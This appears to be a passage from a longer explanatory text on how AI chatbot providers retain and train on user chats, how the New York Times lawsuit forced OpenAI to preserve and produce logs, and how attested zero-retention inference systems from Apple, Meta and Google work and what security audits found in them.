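The standard terms for the three largest services, leaving aside exceptions for safety and legal duties, compare as follows. The OpenAI column draws partly on OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), and the business terms for Anthropic come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

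| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on individuals' chats | While "Improve the model for everyone" is on | While the model-improvement setting is on | While "Keep Activity" is on |
| After an individual deletes a chat | Deletion within 30 days | Deletion from main storage within 30 days | Google starts deletion immediately, but keeps chats that reviewers have read for up to three years |
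| Limit without deletion by the user | None stated for ordinary chats | Up to five years for copies in training systems | 18 months, unless the user changes it |
| Business accounts | No training by default; API logs last 30 days | Outside the 2025 training change; API data lasts 30 days | Administrators control how long the Gemini app keeps chats |

Google's Keep Activity setting is on by default for adults. When it is off, Google still keeps chats for up to 72 hours, and Gemini loses access to connected services such as Gmail, Calendar and Photos. Users therefore have to give up useful features to keep all their chats out of training, but they can exclude individual conversations by using temporary chats.

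Human review creates another exception. Google separates chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, then keeps the reviewed copies for up to three years. This separation protects users from the reviewers, but it also means deleting account activity does not delete those copies. In April 2025, Google's terms for Workspace, its service for organisations, ruled out human review of Gemini app chats and training on them.

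Rating an answer can make a chat available for model development even after the user has opted out. If a Gemini user has Keep Activity off but rates an answer, Google may collect the previous 24 hours of chats with the rating, use them to develop its models and keep them for up to three years. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it may train on this feedback. Anthropic can also use chats flagged by its safety systems to train models for its safeguards team, even without the user's general permission.

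Safety concerns have also reduced businesses' choices about retention. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable class of models, even for customers whose agreements otherwise provide for zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives much the same reason as OpenAI did, that some misuse is visible only across many requests, and adds the example of an attacker who tries hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request. A recorded approval process controls human access to the stored text.

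### When a court overrides deletion

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*, 2025).

OpenAI argued that the order was far too broad. At a hearing, Wang replied that the order was not permanent and that the data would not become public (Bloomberg, *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case*, 2025). District judge Sidney Stein let the order stand in June. He considered it reasonable to infer that some users might delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025).

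The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers, but not Enterprise or Edu customers. It had no effect on API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no record of their queries. The obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI said in October that it still held a limited set of user data from April to September under restricted access.

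The publishers also wanted to read chats. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million with personal details removed, then offered only the chats that a search had connected to the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce the entire sample, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the court relied on the reduced number of chats, the removal of personal details and an order limiting use of the material. The court also distinguished the case from one about secret wiretaps, because ChatGPT users had supplied their chats voluntarily.

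OpenAI had tens of billions of logs. If the sample was drawn at random from 20 billion, a user with 200 chats among them had about an 18% chance that at least one was included. Removing personal details lowers that user's risk but does not eliminate it, as the experiments on re-identifying people from redacted text showed. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied and added controls to prevent the publishers from copying irrelevant material.

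In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that these conversations dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing protected works. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, described them as "recently discovered". If so, a company can hold a very large collection of chats without knowing it, or at least without accounting for them in a case about those records.

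### What a policy can prove

A privacy policy is good evidence of what a company allows itself to do, but not of everything it actually does. Terms that allow training on consumer chats, for example, do not show that a particular chat was used to train a model. A promise not to keep or use data is harder to rely on, because outsiders usually cannot check it and the company may be wrong about its own records. Services with verifiable non-retention try to solve this problem, but users of most chatbots have to trust the operator.

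A policy also describes how data moves through a company, not what a model has learned. If the woman's chats were used in training, the model may have retained almost nothing from them, or it may be able to repeat an unusual detail. A model that wasn't trained on her chats could still infer the same facts from her current query or encounter them in another person's data.

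## Services built to retain nothing

Zero-retention agreements for businesses have the same weakness. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, points out that such an agreement states a policy but gives customers no evidence that the provider's software follows it. In November 2026, the security company Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several AI providers, some involving requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter then stopped listing 125 model endpoints as eligible for such requests.

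Apple, Meta and Google have each built a service that uses *attestation*, a cryptographic way to show which software a remote server is running. The server's hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software, called a *measurement*, and signs it with a key that belongs to that machine. Any change to the software changes the measurement. The user's device, or a system it relies on, checks that the measurement belongs to an approved version before the user's data reaches the server.

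### One request through Apple's servers

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. A server has to read a request to answer it, so Apple could not use the end-to-end encryption that keeps a messaging company from reading messages. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the alternative, servers that can run only approved software and keep nothing after they reply.

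Suppose the woman asks her phone to improve a letter to her landlord, which explains that the ramp is for her father, who has just come home from hospital. If the phone's own model cannot manage this, the request takes the following route:

1. The phone prepares a request with the letter and the name of the model it needs. It attaches a single-use credential, which shows that the request is valid but not who sent it.
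2. A load balancer, which has no information about the sender, offers a small group of servers. The phone checks that each one's measurement matches a version in a public log.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.
4. A relay run by another company passes the request on, hiding the phone's network address from Apple.
5. One of the servers decrypts the letter, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

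Two further measures limit the damage if a programming error leaves a copy behind. The server periodically recycles the memory that handled users' data. It also encrypts its disk with random keys that it replaces at every reboot and never saves, so nobody can read what it wrote before the reboot. How long a stray copy could last depends on how often Apple recycles the memory and reboots the server, and Apple's description gives no interval for either.

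Engineers running an ordinary cloud service can usually log in to a live server, and may copy user data by accident while fixing a fault. Apple left out remote login and general-purpose logging. Only performance measurements and log entries that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the server.

Apple also promises to publish the program files for every version it uses, so researchers can look for code that breaks these rules. It has up to 90 days after adding a version to the public log to publish them. A version that secretly copied letters could therefore run for weeks before outsiders could examine it, though Apple could not later remove the log entry without detection.

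Hiding the sender makes it harder to build a profile from intercepted requests. An attacker who controlled a server that could read 1% of all requests would see, on average, about two of the woman's 200 queries, and couldn't use the routing information to link them. The attacker might still link them from the text of the letters if both mentioned the same landlord.

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where NVIDIA processors run its most demanding models. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new Siri uses this kind of hardware and that software chief Craig Federighi said the system never stores user data. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that its requirements are unchanged and that it still controls which software its devices will trust. For components that could leak data if somebody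 tampered with them, the evidence comes from at least two independent vendors. The early preview lacked some of the protections, which Apple planned to phase in over the summer.

### How Meta and Google do it

Meta's Private Processing system handles tasks such as summarising unread WhatsApp messages. A coordinating program, the orchestrator, receives each request and passes it to one or more models. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), in its October 2026 version, states that the orchestrator has no access to a database and never writes the content of a request to storage. The model servers have persistent KV caches switched off, so keys and values last only as long as the request. This also prevents cache timing from revealing other people's prompts.

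In a conversation, the phone therefore has to resend the earlier turns with every message. If the woman's 200 queries formed one conversation, with 100 tokens in each query and 1,000 in each reply, the service would process about 22 million tokens, roughly 100 times as many as with a cache that lasted all year.

Some information leaves Meta's protected servers. If a question needs recent facts, the model writes a web search, which goes unencrypted to Meta's ordinary systems and then to a search company. Meta does not attach the user's identity, and it allows at most five searches per prompt, each of up to 100 characters. A search for stairlift grants in a small town could still reveal a lot about the person who asked. Users can see every search and turn the feature off. For some features, requests go directly to the chosen server after the connection is set up, which may show Meta the user's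 network address but not the content.

In November 2025, Google launched Private AI Compute, which uses Gemini models for Pixel phone features such as suggestions and summaries of recordings. Google promises in *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) that the data is accessible to the user and "no one else, not even Google". As in Apple's system, outside companies run relays that hide users' network addresses. The Hacker News (2025) lists other protections, including anonymous tokens and no remote login to the model hardware.

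| | Apple | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hardware | Apple chips; NVIDIA processors in Google's data centres since June 2026 | NVIDIA processors, with AMD chips protecting the server | Google's own processors |
| What outsiders can examine | Program files for every version in use | Server code, but not the models or their standing instructions | Fingerprints of programs at launch; a public software record by September 2026 |
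| User content kept between requests | None | None | None so far, but Google plans an encrypted memory |

Apple's and Meta's apps check the server's attestation themselves, whereas in the system Google launched, Google's own systems checked the server on the phone's behalf. The phone encrypted its request to a key held by one internal Google system, which would decrypt data only for servers that a second internal system had approved.

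### What reviewers found

The security company Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks examining Meta's system before its launch. The resulting report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, Meta fully resolved 16 before launch, partly addressed four, and deliberately left the remaining eight, which were all minor or informational.

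One serious flaw was that the server loaded some configuration files after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious employee could have used such a file to make the server run extra code that copied every message elsewhere. Because the measurement did not cover these files, it would still have matched the approved version, and phones would have kept sending messages.

Attestation shows which program a server is running, but what the program does also depends on the data it reads. Suppose an approved program deletes every letter unless a settings file is set to keep copies. If the measurement covers the program but not the file, a phone cannot verify whether the server will delete the letter. The operator has to include the file in the measurement or make the program reject any setting that would let it keep copies. Meta now rejects dangerous settings in the configuration files.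 It also now includes another previously unmeasured input, the host machine's description of its hardware, in its start-up checks.

Attestation also has to be recent. Before the review, an attacker who had broken into one protected server could have saved its keys and attestation and used them to run a fake server indefinitely. Resetting the real servers would not have helped, because users' messages would have gone to the fake one. Meta now includes a random number from the user's connection in each attestation, so an old one no longer works.

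A second team, from the security company NCC Group, spent 115 working days reviewing WhatsApp's message summaries. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) examined the source code and inspected the systems, and confirmed in *Security and Privacy Assessment* that user data did not persist after processing. They reported 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16. One finding was that an attacker could have kept using an old version of the server software with known weaknesses.

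Their conclusion still depends on trust in several companies. Fastly runs the relay that hides users' addresses, and Cloudflare keeps the log of approved software. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that both have contracts with Meta rather than with WhatsApp's users, so the risk to their reputations is the main thing deterring them from helping Meta target someone. The review also covered only message summaries, while Meta's 2026 white paper describes AI conversations and web searches as well.

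NCC Group described Google's system more cautiously than Google did in its announcement. After reviews totalling 100 working days, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, found strong protection against a rogue employee but concluded that user data could still be exposed if Google, "as a whole organization, decides to do so". For example, Google could have its internal systems approve a modified server that sent copies of the data elsewhere.

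They regard some power of this kind as unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware can add a hidden way to copy the data it processes. Mathematical methods can compute on data without revealing it, but they can handle only simple tasks, and a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation. Apple has the same power over servers that use its own chips. Meta buys its chips from AMD and NVIDIA, so it would need a manufacturer's help to copy data this way, and its threat model excludes that possibility.

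The reviewers also found that, under particular conditions, someone might be able to identify users from timing in Google's address-hiding relay. They rated this hard to exploit, and Google argued that traffic from many users makes it difficult to match a request to a person.

Publishing the software for Apple's system has already helped an outsider find a flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how an outside researcher used Apple's research tools to find a flaw in the way its servers are set up, for which Apple paid $150,000. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over that set-up process.

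### A server that forgets and a phone that remembers

These systems mainly limit what the operator holds. If the hardware and software work as described, the company has no readable copy of the woman's letter once it has sent the answer, so an employee cannot look it up later and a court cannot demand it. A court might order the company to start keeping copies, but on Apple's system this would require new software, which phones would not use unless Apple entered it in the public log.

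They also limit what an outsider can extract. Somebody who breaks into a server after it has deleted the letter cannot steal it, and other customers cannot get it out of a memory store or cache. An attacker who controls a server while it is working is more dangerous. Meta acknowledges that each protected server handles several users, so breaking into one could expose messages from more than one person.

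None of this limits what the model can use during an episode, because a phone can store years of messages, appointments and earlier conversations and send whatever seems relevant. Apple's upgraded assistant needs deep access to personal data to run errands across apps, according to *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026). An assistant asked to arrange delivery of the ramp might therefore receive the landlord's emails and the father's hospital appointments, even if its server had never handled a request from the woman before.

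Resetting the server does little to reduce the risk of manipulation, which worries Kumar and Garrabrant, if the model begins each episode with detailed information about the user. But the design does stop the server from combining what different users send. The server can use the woman's history to answer her, but it can't link that history to the similar problems of three of her neighbours.

Sending history also weakens the protection that comes from hiding the sender. An attacker who intercepts the last message of a long conversation gets the whole conversation, whereas intercepting two separate queries reveals two small facts about the user. Software on the phone should therefore send as little as the task requires, although models did badly at leaving out partly relevant facts in tests by Gupta and colleagues.

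Keeping the history on phones spreads the risk. Apple argues that data stored only on people's devices has no central point of attack, so a thief who unlocks the woman's phone gets her history but not other customers'. She can also delete her history without relying on the operator. WhatsApp lets users record what their phones have sent to Private Processing and export a report. This makes the service easier to check, although a saved report is another copy to protect.

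A server that keeps nothing is also less able to detect misuse spread over many requests. Meta and Google run safety checks inside their protected systems. Those checks can compare a request with earlier ones only if the user's device resends those, and a malicious user could leave out the parts that reveal the misuse.

Google now plans to keep history on its servers too. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory that works across a user's devices. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that each user would have an encrypted store whose keys exist only on that user's devices. When the model needs something from the store, the device connects to a protected server, which decrypts the data, answers the request, adds any new context and encrypts the store again.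 Google says the devices will be able to verify the server's software before sending personal data.

If this works as planned, Google will hold the memory store but be unable to read it. The model's memory will still grow from one session to the next and have the same problems as other memory stores, because encryption does not prevent the assistant from using its notes badly.

### Improving a service without reading its queries

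A company that cannot read users' requests cannot train on them. Apple promises to use the data only to fulfil the request. Meta says the same of its orchestrator, and Google aims for its system to process data only for the task the user requested. These commitments rule out a retraining loop like Cursor's.

The companies can still train on data from elsewhere, such as public text, paid testers' conversations or chats from ordinary services. Private AI Compute, for example, runs Gemini models, so a model that keeps nothing from the woman's requests could have been trained on somebody else's Gemini app chats before it reached the protected server. Attestation can show that a server is using an approved set of weights, but not whose data went into them. Meta records fingerprints of its models in the public log but keeps the models private, so outside researchers cannot test the weights for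 memorised text.

Software on the phone could learn from private requests without sending them anywhere. The phone has the woman's original letter, the suggested version and the version she finally sent, which the software could use to adapt the phone's own model to her style. Phones could also improve the shared model through federated learning, but the adjustments they sent would need clipping and added noise, which would reduce accuracy.

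Collecting noisy totals is less demanding. Each phone could use the coin-flip method described earlier to report whether its user kept a suggestion. With a million phones, the estimated acceptance rate would have a standard error of at most 0.1 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect most useful differences between two versions of a model, but the company would not learn what was wrong with a rejected letter. Repeated reports from the same person would also use up more of their privacy budget.

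In the NCC Group report, Google cites its confidential federated analytics system as an example of software open to public inspection, not as a way to improve Private AI Compute. Apple's and Meta's design documents describe statistics for keeping their servers running. Apple allows only a restricted set of metrics to leave its servers. Meta reviews its service counters before exporting them but doesn't filter them further, because they contain only numbers. Exact numbers can still expose individuals, as the employer's prenatal-care totals did, so a company would need to add noise to such counts before using them to study its users.
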